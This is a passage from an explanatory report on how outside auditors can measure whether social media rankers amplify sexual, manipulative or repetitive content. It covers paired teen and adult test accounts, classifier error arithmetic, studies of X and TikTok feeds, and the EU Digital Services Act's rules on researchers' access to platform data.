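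The bill also leaves some questions to regulators. It doesn't say whether retraining a model on new data counts as a change in design, which matters for a ranker that learns continuously from what users do. Regulators could exempt changes that prevent immediate harm without increasing engagement or revenue. Under such an exemption, Meta might not have had to test its emergency measures of 2020 against the holdout group.

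### Has anyone adopted one?

As of early December 2026, no platform appears to have committed to a permanent holdout with public results and outside access, and no law appears to require one. Twitter's holdout came closest to being permanent, but Twitter alone decided who could use it and what to publish.

Two US states have considered the idea. The Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026), which Senator Sue Rezin introduced in February, copies most of the model bill, including the 12-month holdouts and annual audits. It was still in a Senate committee in the spring. NPR Illinois' *Illinois bill limits how social media companies can target feeds to children* (2026) reports that on the last day of the session, lawmakers instead passed a bill about children's use of social media. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026), introduced in March, contains nearly the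 same holdout requirements as the Illinois proposal. In Alabama, House Bill 171 takes up other parts of the Knight-Georgetown Institute's programme, and the institute praised its provisions on transparency and user control.

The nearest law in force, the Minnesota Legislature's earlier *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), requires platforms to describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users and to publish certain results, including how each version affected people's viewing of content that breaks the platform's rules or that users consider low in quality. An experiment that increased exposure to banned pornography or scams should therefore appear in the disclosures, but an increase in exposure to permitted political posts might not, unless users had rated those posts or said whether they wanted them. The law doesn't require platforms to run any experiments.

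Lawmakers passed that law in 2024, and it took effect in July 2025. According to the Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’*, NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued to block the law the day before it took effect, arguing that its requirements violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2026 the Minnesota Legislature amended the law but kept the duty to disclose experiments. The amended version takes effect in July 2027.

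## How can sexual and manipulative amplification be detected?

Auditors can look up a politician's party to determine which side the politician is on, but no similar register exists for sexual or manipulative posts. Whether a post is too sexual depends partly on the viewer's age, and whether it manipulates depends on what the viewer knows, wants and can resist. Auditors therefore have to record who received a post as well as what it contained.

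### A standard that changes with age

An underwear advertisement may be acceptable in an adult's feed but not in a 13-year-old's. Article 28 of the EU's DSA also sets a separate standard for minors, requiring every platform open to them to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security for them (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on this duty count everyone under 18 as a minor.

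A yes-or-no label for "sexual" doesn't fit this standard well, because people disagree about what a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old may see. An auditor could instead grade posts as not sexual, suggestive, nude or explicit, and report how much of each grade every age group received. Readers with different views of what is acceptable could then all use the results.

As with scams, the number of explicit posts a teenager sees matters more than the amplification ratio, since most people would say the right number is zero. The ratio still helps show whether the posts came from the ranker or from the accounts the teenager follows.

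Labeling posts won't reveal every risk. In July 2026, the European Commission sent TikTok preliminary findings about minors' accounts. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, explains that TikTok can recommend public videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user, which could lead to unwanted contact from potential perpetrators. A teenager's dance video isn't sexual, but a ranker trained on viewing time might send it mainly to adults who linger on such videos. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the audiences of videos posted by teenagers and by adults, using records that only the platform has.

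### Reading pictures without keeping illegal ones

The TikTok audits of political content relied heavily on transcripts, but a sexual video may contain no speech. A model that labels sexual content therefore has to examine the images, sound and caption together. It also has to sample frames often enough to catch short scenes. If it samples one frame every ten seconds, it will miss a three-second scene 70% of the time.

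Explicit posts are probably rare in most teenagers' feeds, so false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose explicit videos make up 0.2% of one feed and 0.4% of another, and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of all other videos.

| Per 10,000 videos | Feed with 0.2% explicit | Feed with 0.4% explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit videos flagged | 19 | 38 |
| Other videos flagged | 100 | 100 |
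| Total flagged | 119 | 138 |

The second feed has twice as many explicit videos, but the classifier's totals give a ratio of only 1.16. If people check every flagged video and discard the false alarms, the ratio returns to 2.

If an audit records n independent videos and finds no explicit ones, the true share could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the 95% confidence level. With 7,000 videos, that is about one in 2,300. At that rate, a teenager who watches 500 videos a day would see an explicit one about every five days.

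The law makes checking harder. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, and researchers are generally not exempt. A sock puppet account that saves everything in its feed could store such an image automatically. Auditors can lower the risk by keeping only each post's identifier, time and label, and by reporting suspected abuse to the authorities without copying it, but other researchers then can't recheck the labels. Platforms and child-protection organisations can match uploads against digital fingerprints of known illegal images, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file.

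### Teenage and adult accounts in pairs

Auditors can test whether a platform treats teenagers differently by running pairs of accounts that differ only in declared age. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, did this on TikTok to study advertising. They ran three pairs for ten days, each with one minor and one adult of the same gender, location and interests. Models that read both images and text sorted 7,095 videos into four groups:

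- formal advertisements, which TikTok is paid to show
- promotions that the creator disclosed
- promotions that the creator did not disclose
- videos with no commercial purpose.

The models found advertising of some kind in 1,346 of the videos. The researchers checked how often the subject of the advertising matched the account's interests, which would suggest that TikTok had used a profile of the user. The DSA bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on such profiles, but its definition covers only formal advertisements. The minors' accounts received few of these, with no evidence of profiling. Disclosed and undisclosed promotions matched the minors' interests, and the match was strongest for the undisclosed ones.

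Solarova and colleagues report that this profiling was five to eight times stronger than the profiling in formal advertisements shown to adults. That figure compares different kinds of advertising as well as different ages, so it doesn't mean that TikTok profiled minors five to eight times as much as adults. Three pairs is also a very small sample, however many videos they watched. The finding is still important because the ranker personalised promotions for minors even where TikTok's advertising system apparently obeyed the law.

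The same design would work for sexual content. If a teenager's account and an adult's account behave identically and receive suggestive videos at nearly the same rate, the declared age gives the teenager little protection. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* cites an earlier study that found no difference between youth and adult accounts in exposure to harmful content on TikTok. Harmful content is a broader category than sexual content, so an audit would have to count sexual videos separately.

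### Did X's ranker spread Grok's images?

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask the Grok chatbot to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to undress children or put them in sexualised poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that users generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X. The estimate is evidence of a grave failure in the image generator, but it doesn't show how X's ranker treated the images, because it counts images and not views.

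It is easy to confuse an increase in the number of images with an increase in the average number of impressions per image, because total exposure is the product of the two. In this invented example, exposure rises fivefold for two different reasons.

| | Images posted | Average impressions | Total impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 |
| Generator makes more images | 5,000 | 200 | 1,000,000 |
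| Ranker favours the images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

An auditor would need the average impressions for sexual images and for other images from similar accounts. These figures should cover only the home feed, since people can also reach an image through a reply thread, a profile or a link. X's published code keeps some sexual posts out of recommendations to people who don't follow the author. A sock puppet could test that filter by counting the sexual posts it receives from accounts it doesn't follow.

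X's reports help little in detecting amplification. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk assessments under the DSA mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people in images, which took effect in December 2026, should reduce the number of these images but doesn't regulate how feeds rank them.

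### Three ways to define manipulation

Almost any persuasive post could count as manipulative if the definition is loose enough. An auditor needs one that leads to a measurement.

| Working definition | What an auditor can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a weakness | Whether the ranker feeds a harmful interest, especially in vulnerable people, as readily as a harmless one | The auditor has to establish who is vulnerable |
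| Bypassing judgement | Hidden advertising, compulsive use, and whether deliberate choices change the feed | Heavy use can have other causes |
| Serving what people click but say they don't want | The gap between the ranker's choices and users' stated preferences | People may want divisive posts, or misreport what they want |

Undisclosed promotions fairly clearly bypass judgement, since viewers can't discount a sales pitch they don't recognise. Compulsive use is harder to attribute to a ranker. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, the Commission said that TikTok had disregarded indicators such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. Both are easy to measure with the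 platform's data, but autoplay, notifications and insomnia can also raise them. To isolate the ranker's effect, an auditor would have to compare people who use the same app with different rankers.

The best evidence is for a gap between what people click on and what they ideally want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared an algorithm that recommended what people actually wanted at the time with one that recommended what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first algorithm's recommendations and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Asking people afterwards whether their time was well spent can therefore give a different result from counting clicks or asking about enjoyment.

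Stated preferences aren't a perfect guide either. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults curated a news feed by hand, and four produced something like an engagement-driven feed. Two did this deliberately by imagining they were the company. The other two knew little about US politics and picked attention-grabbing posts without meaning to.

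### Asking people about every post

Milli and colleagues used this definition to audit Twitter in February 2023. Their browser extension collected the top posts from each person's ranked feed while an overlay hid them, so that people didn't see the posts before rating them. The 806 participants then each rated about 20 posts, mixed together from their ranked and chronological feeds. For each post, they said whether they wanted to see others like it, which emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. If the post was political, they also said how it changed their view of each side.

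The table shows the difference that ranking made, in standard deviations of the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger in all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger in political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
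| Wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the ranker's choices. Only the political posts fit the pattern of content people engage with but don't want, and the gap was modest. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random political post from the chronological feed would be rated higher than one from the ranked feed about 55% of the time. The ranked posts made readers both happier (+0.12) and angrier (+0.27), though the researchers had expected less anger.

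The definition has a flaw. Milli and colleagues built an alternative feed from people's stated preferences, and it contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. A ranker could therefore satisfy the definition while showing attacks on the other party to people who enjoy them. As a partial remedy, the researchers chose the less hostile posts among those that readers rated equally, which greatly reduced hostility without showing more posts from the reader's own side.

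These results have several limitations. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and repeated questions may have tired them. Asking people to judge every post also makes them more thoughtful than they are when scrolling. Participants' politics could have affected how they labelled hostility, although GPT-4's labels gave similar results.

### When the ranker works against people's values

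In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values instead of about individual posts. In September and October 2024, they collected the ranked and Following feeds of 715 US users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A language model trained on human judgements labelled how strongly each post expressed 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. The baseline was posts from the accounts each person followed, so the results don't cover posts from accounts they didn't follow.

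The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and −1 if they are opposite:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

where n is the number of values ranked. Here is an invented example with four values.

| Value | Person's ranking | Ranker's ranking | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 4 | 9 |
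| Tradition | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Achievement | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Enjoyment | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ is 1 − 72 ÷ 60, or −0.2. The ranker keeps three of the values in the person's order but puts the most important one last.

On X, the values in posts from followed accounts agreed fairly well with people's own values (a correlation of 0.302), and equally well for both parties. The values that the ranker amplified had an average correlation of −0.150 with people's own, which suggests that it tends to promote the opposite values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* found no correlation between X's order and the order people got when they ranked their feeds by chosen values, which suggests instead that X's ranking doesn't depend on those values.

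| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranker amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Users didn't notice the full extent of the mismatch. On average, both Democrats and Republicans thought the ranker slightly favoured their values, so an auditor who only asked people about their feeds would have missed the mismatch. A second study also found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.199) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037).

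Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the pattern. Democrats may reply to posts that offend them, and the ranker may treat those replies as interest and show them more such posts. X does weight a predicted reply much more than a like (ten times as much in August 2026). But the evidence for this loop is thin. Replies were 6.8% of recorded actions, which implies only about 65 replies among the 961 labelled actions from 149 people. Ziv Epstein also describes the work as observational in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

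The party gap could also have a simpler explanation. The ranker amplified posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and demoted posts about caring and about protecting nature. If it did this for all users, their feeds would suit Republicans better regardless of which posts Democrats replied to. An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by asking a random half of users to stop replying to posts they oppose.

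Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that angry replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait". He said X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", which had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The code X published in August raises that weight from 5 to 20, which adds 15 but only quadruples it. Outsiders can't check the claimed reduction without knowing how X defined ragebait, but they could repeat the 2024 study on X's current ranker.

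### Why drift needs a sequence

Some harm comes from repetition. Someone who is comforted by one video about loneliness may not be comforted by two hundred in a row. The average share of such videos hides this difference, as two invented feeds show.

| | Scattered feed | Clustered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sad video follows some other video | 20% | 2.5% |
| Chance that a sad video follows a sad video | 20% | 90% |
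| Overall share of sad videos | 20% | 20% |
| Average run of sad videos | 1.25 | 10 |

This is a Markov model, in which the chance of each kind of video depends only on the previous video. If p is the chance that a sad video follows another, sad videos come in runs that average 1 ÷ (1 − p) videos. Auditors who shuffled the videos before analysing them would find the two feeds identical.

*Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026) analysed accounts with different interests using Markov models and other methods. TikTok strongly amplified videos that matched an account's interests, typically within the first 200 videos, while the variety of hashtags fell sharply. An audit that compared only the second week with the third could miss most of this change.

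Drift is a gradual change in what a feed contains. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* measures changes in the share of videos that match any of the user's interests, the share of those that concern a polarising topic, and how the polarising videos divide between opposing views. The researchers ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Most had an interest in the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to identify which videos suited each account, and the account then played those videos in full, liked them and bookmarked them.

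Suppose an account is interested in the flat earth and cooking. Its first 100 videos include 10 about the flat earth and 10 about cooking, and a later 100 include 12 about the flat earth and 48 about cooking. The share of videos matching the account's interests has risen from 20% to 60%, but the flat-earth share of those matching videos has fallen from 50% to 20%. TikTok has steered the user towards cooking, even though the user sees more flat-earth videos than before.

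Across more than 80,000 videos, TikTok personalised feeds much more strongly for cooking than for the polarising topics, except US politics. For vaccines and climate change, it steered accounts towards neutral videos. Ranking by engagement therefore doesn't lead users to increasingly one-sided videos on every subject. Political feeds drifted towards videos opposing the right, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found a Republican skew in 2024. The researchers suggest that events in the country may explain this. Criticism of a Republican government would be one example.

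Each combination of topic and view had only four accounts in each main group, and the test of GPT-4.1's labels for views used 50 videos per topic. The accounts also used TikTok's website, and Mosnar and colleagues had found that likes made there might not reach the ranker. The results may therefore reflect what the accounts watched more than what they liked.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

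In the most consequential test of drift so far, the European Commission announced on 6 November 2026 that TikTok had probably broken the DSA through the "rabbit hole effect" of its ranker (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The Commission is concerned that the more a user interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. This closely matches the definition of manipulation as exploiting a weakness, although the Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok intended the effect.

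*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the European Commission's analysis covered about 20,000 videos. Investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They consulted psychiatrists, psychologists and system designers, and obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. Officials said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. The Commission keeps its specific tests secret so that platforms can't game them, which is understandable but prevents other researchers from repeating the work.

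The Commission also examined whether users can change what their feed shows them. It concluded that TikTok's measures to vary the feed are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the ranker gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. An auditor can test whether the button has a lasting effect by pressing it and tracking the subject's share of the feed long enough to see whether it rises again. If the share falls from 40% to 10% and returns to 35% after 300 videos, an auditor who stops after 50 will conclude that the button works.

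TikTok rejects the findings. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) quotes the company as calling the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and saying that users have "direct and intuitive control". TikTok can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, and could fine the company up to 6% of its global annual turnover.

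TikTok's risk report does little to settle the dispute. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) notes that the company acknowledges the risk of repeated exposure and uses "dispersion" models to break up runs of similar videos. But TikTok doesn't report how much repetition these models allow. It cites removals of videos that broke its rules as evidence that the remaining risk is moderate, but dispersion is meant for videos that don't break them. A useful report would give the lengths of runs before and after dispersion.

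*TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that TikTok kept a measure against repetitive feeds from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, to study engagement. One of those users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that, according to the company's internal review of his account, he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in two weeks, about 535 a day, and 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggle.

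One person's history can't show what the measure would have changed, or what caused a death. Comparing the 15 million users with everyone else could show whether the measure shortened runs of such videos. Withholding a safety measure to learn its effect on engagement is much harder to justify than an ordinary holdout, and two US senators have demanded an explanation.

### Small changes of opinion

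An auditor could try to detect manipulation by measuring its effect on what people believe. Milli and colleagues asked readers how each post changed their view of the two sides, but warn that these changes may not last. A lasting effect could also be too small to measure.

Suppose a ranker moves opinion by 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. With the usual 80% power at the 5% significance level, an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect the shift. With 5,000 people in two equal groups, it could reliably detect only a shift of about 4 points. Asking the same people before and after reduces the number needed. If their two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the number falls by 64%, to about 14,000 per group.

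A 1-point shift could decide a close vote, but no independent feed experiment so far has been large enough to detect one reliably with a single yes-or-no question.

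## What do data-access laws let outside auditors see?

Few research teams can recruit tens of thousands of people for an experiment, but large platforms already log which posts appear in the feeds of far more people. These logs contain most of what an audit of amplification needs, although they can't show what anyone came to believe. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main law that gives outsiders a right to ask for these logs.

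The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists X, TikTok, Meta and LinkedIn among the companies covered, and reports that the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026. Bluesky doesn't appear to be on the list, so researchers probably can't use these rules to study its prompted ranker, Attie.

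| Route | Who may ask | What they can get | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data, Article 40(12) | Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations | Data that users can already see on the platform | "Without undue delay", with no number of days |
| Non-public data, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Internal records needed to study risks in the EU | 80 working days for the regulator's decision, then a deadline for the platform |
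| Risk assessments and audits | Anyone can read the published versions | The platform's account of its risks and a paid auditor's opinion | Once a year |
| Investigations | The Commission | Internal data, documents and explanations of algorithms | No fixed limit |

Very large platforms must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Auditors in the EU can use this feed as a baseline, although the law doesn't require it to be chronological.

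### Public data and the fine against X

People at non-profit bodies can request public data from platforms, as university researchers can, according to *Researchers’ access to data*, a guide from Romania's regulator, ANCOM. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what they need. They apply directly to the platform, so the company they want to study makes the first decision. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. She said that platforms handle these requests very differently, don't always respond and disagree about which data is public.

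The Commission enforced this duty on 5 December 2025, when it fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. Pingen (2025), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, describes three breaches: X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, its advertisement archive was unreliable, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data. X's terms of service barred researchers from collecting that data independently, for instance by scraping (copying pages automatically).

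Mosnar and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) lets sock-puppet auditors break a platform's terms of service. The decision supports that argument for scraping public pages, but it doesn't settle whether auditors may open fake accounts to do it.

X then had 90 working days to propose remedies for the advertising archive and for researchers' access. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* reports that the Commission expects free access to public data through X's API (an interface through which programs request data), better screening of applicants and much faster decisions. According to *La Comisión acepta el plan de acción de X*, the European Board for Digital Services, which is made up of national regulators, considered the changes partly adequate but the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient.

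The Commission accepted the plan anyway on 15 July 2026, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry it out under enhanced supervision. An external auditor will assess the changes, and X must follow any recommendations in full. It is too early to judge whether access has improved, because the deadline falls in mid-January 2027, more than 13 months after the fine. Even if X complies fully, this route will give researchers only public data.

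A separate public database tracks platforms' moderation actions almost in real time (European Commission, 2025). It could help an auditor study a labelling model that removes or restricts posts, but it doesn't show how many people would otherwise have seen those posts.

### More than a year of requests for internal data

Researchers can obtain exposure logs and other internal records only under Article 40(4). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. This delegated act, a set of rules that the European Commission adopts under a power in the main law, took effect on 29 October 2025.

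Applicants must belong to a research organisation, declare that they are independent of commercial interests and promise to publish their results free of charge. They must also explain why they need the data and how they will protect it. Researchers outside the EU can apply, but only to study risks within it. An application covers one platform, so a study comparing X with TikTok needs two applications.

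The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to grant researchers access. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their own national regulator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. If the Irish regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which states what the platform must provide, how and by when.

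The platform can ask for changes on two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that providing access would create a significant risk to the security of its service or to confidential information, especially trade secrets. If the regulator disagrees, the platform can propose mediation at its own expense, and the time limits are long.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, with extensions in justified cases |
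| Platform asks for changes | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Up to 40 working days |

Together these come to 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or about 33 weeks, not counting extensions, lawsuits or the time the platform needs to deliver the data. X adjusts its ranking weights much more often than that, so the ranker researchers applied to study will often have been replaced by the time they receive the data. They can still study the old version if the platform kept dated records of it.

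So far, hardly anyone has got beyond the first step. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counts 49 applications by 19 May 2026. A day later, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. Weller said in mid-September that regulators had still approved none, and no report of an approval seems to have appeared since. The number of refusals is harder to establish, because the Commission described the 49 applications as under assessment even though Ireland had already rejected at least one application in February.

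Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, give a candid account of that rejection. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar wanted to study how paid political content had spread on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened, and received a refusal on 19 February 2026. They had failed five of the seven criteria:

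- proof that they qualified as vetted researchers
- independence from commercial interests
- security and confidentiality
- justification of the data and the periods they asked for
- an explanation of what they would publish and how they would protect personal data.

The two researchers failed to prove their status partly because they submitted documents in a language the Irish regulator doesn't accept. They had applied before much of the official guidance existed, and had prepared their security plans to the standard research funders normally accept. They now advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. That would be much harder for a small research group than for a large university.

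Most of these problems concern what the applicants failed to document, so the refusal reveals little about what TikTok may withhold. If regulators had approved no applications by September, no platform had yet had to defend a trade-secrecy claim under this procedure.

Under this procedure, the platform also learns in advance what researchers want to measure and could adjust its ranker for the study. Auditors can reduce this risk by requesting records from before they applied.

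### When the data is incomplete

Auditors also need the data they can access to be accurate. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe TikTok's research API as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". In part of their application, they requested public posts from certain hashtags and accounts that they couldn't reliably get through the API. The delegated act lets researchers request data that is available elsewhere if they can justify it, for instance by documenting faults that make the other source unreliable.

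Missing posts bias an audit most when they differ from the posts that remain. Suppose 10 of the 100 videos in a feed are scams, and the platform later removes 5 of the scams. If the API returns only the surviving videos, an auditor will find 5 scams among 95 videos, or 5.3%, when the feed that users saw had 10%.

A platform can also distort the result by choosing the sample. Suppose a feed has a million impressions, half of popular posts and half of obscure ones. Partisan posts account for 30% of the popular half and 10% of the obscure half, or 20% overall. If the platform supplies a random one in 100 of the popular impressions but only one in 1,000 of the obscure ones, partisan posts will make up about 28% of the sample.

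| | Popular posts | Obscure posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions in the sample | 5,000 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Partisan impressions in the sample | 1,500 | 50 | 1,550 |
| Estimated partisan impressions in the feed | 150,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |

The sample's raw partisan share is 28%. An auditor who knows the sampling rates can multiply each count by 100 or 1,000 and recover the correct 20%. Without those rates, more data would not fix the error. An application should therefore specify how the platform must draw the sample and ask for overall totals to check it against.

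A more basic gap in public data is that a view count doesn't show who saw a post or how it reached them. In this invented example, two posts look equally successful.

| Source of views | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed, people who don't follow the author | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Ranked feed, followers | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Profiles, searches and links | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Public view count | 100,000 | 100,000 |

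The ranker showed Post A to eight times as many non-followers as Post B, but an auditor with only the public count can't see this. The count is also the same whether 100,000 adults each saw a post once or 1,000 teenagers each saw it a hundred times. That difference is often the most important one for sexual posts and videos about sadness.

### Why platforms object

*Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examined ten submissions that platforms made while the Commission was drafting the delegated act. Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and companies tried to narrow its meaning. Booking.com and Amazon wanted it to cover only raw quantitative datasets. X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that platforms shouldn't have to create new data, for example by building new logging systems, and questioned whether researchers were competent to handle the data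 they received.

The privacy argument against access is serious, because a list of everything a person saw over six months can reveal their politics, illnesses or sexuality, and removing the name may not prevent someone from identifying them. But the regulator can require researchers to use a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system in which they analyse records without taking copies away. This protects users but makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. Weller also pointed out that platforms regularly sell customers data that they call too sensitive for researchers.

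Security is a good reason not to publish everything. Spammers who know the exact instructions a labelling model uses to identify spam can write posts that avoid the label, which is why X left those instructions out of its published code. Security is a weaker reason to refuse confidential disclosure to a few researchers whom a regulator has vetted.

The delegated act treats trade secrets similarly. Commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter conditions. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a company has a legitimate interest in keeping its ranker secret from competitors and can protect that interest with secure access and confidentiality agreements.

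Meta's objection to creating new data may be the most effective, because a platform can ask for changes to a request if the data doesn't exist. A platform that deletes its ranking scores after a few minutes has none to give a researcher who asks for them a year later, and the delegated act doesn't require it to start keeping them.

Platforms also have to publish catalogues of the data that researchers may request. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly link to existing datasets and APIs, while the clothing retailer Zalando offers the widest range of data, including results from A/B tests (experiments that show different versions to different users). Weller called the catalogues published so far "highly superficial". Catalogues are supposed to reflect the risks identified in a platform's own risk assessments, so data about a risk that the platform overlooks may be missing. Researchers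 can request unlisted data, but they have to guess that it exists.

### Risk reports and paid auditors

Every year, very large platforms have to assess the systemic risks from their services and algorithms, including illegal content and harm to elections, minors, public health and mental well-being. Each platform also pays an outside firm to audit its compliance. The risk assessments and audit reports should be the easiest way to learn about a ranker, since anyone can read the published versions.

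The 2026 risk reports seem to contain little that an auditor could use to calculate amplification. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) traced four topics through the filings of 12 services: the guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. Ranking was not among them. The assessments now discuss generative AI throughout, but mainly as a source of harmful posts. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but that figure doesn't show how often its ranker recommended them. X acknowledged that AI makes intimate images of people easier to fake, but treated this mostly as a problem with images made elsewhere.

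Vergnolle argues that X should have covered Grok in its three earlier reports, because the chatbot is either part of X's service or a related system, and the law covers both. The same argument would apply to a language model that labels or ranks posts, so a platform couldn't leave it out of the assessment just because a sister company or a supplier had built it.

The Commission has started to challenge weak risk assessments. It fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce and had not examined whether its own recommender amplified illegal products. In preliminary findings about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, the Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary". These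 cases suggest that a platform can't satisfy the law by describing a risk in general terms. A regulator could reasonably demand measurements of what the platform's ranker does.

Paid auditors have a conflict of interest because they depend on the client for income and information. They do sometimes find against their clients, as when FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row and rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking ages across the site. Pornhub again refused to introduce the checks, so even a critical audit may change little unless a regulator acts on it.

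Solarova and colleagues argue that a one-time review of documents or management's assurances can't establish compliance, because the algorithm keeps changing. They recommend testing it repeatedly from the outside. An auditor inside the company could do better by combining such tests with the platform's logs, as long as the auditor, not the company, chooses what to test.

### What the Commission can demand

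The Commission has broader powers than any researcher. It can require a very large platform to hand over information and explain its algorithms, and it can fine the platform for breaking the DSA.

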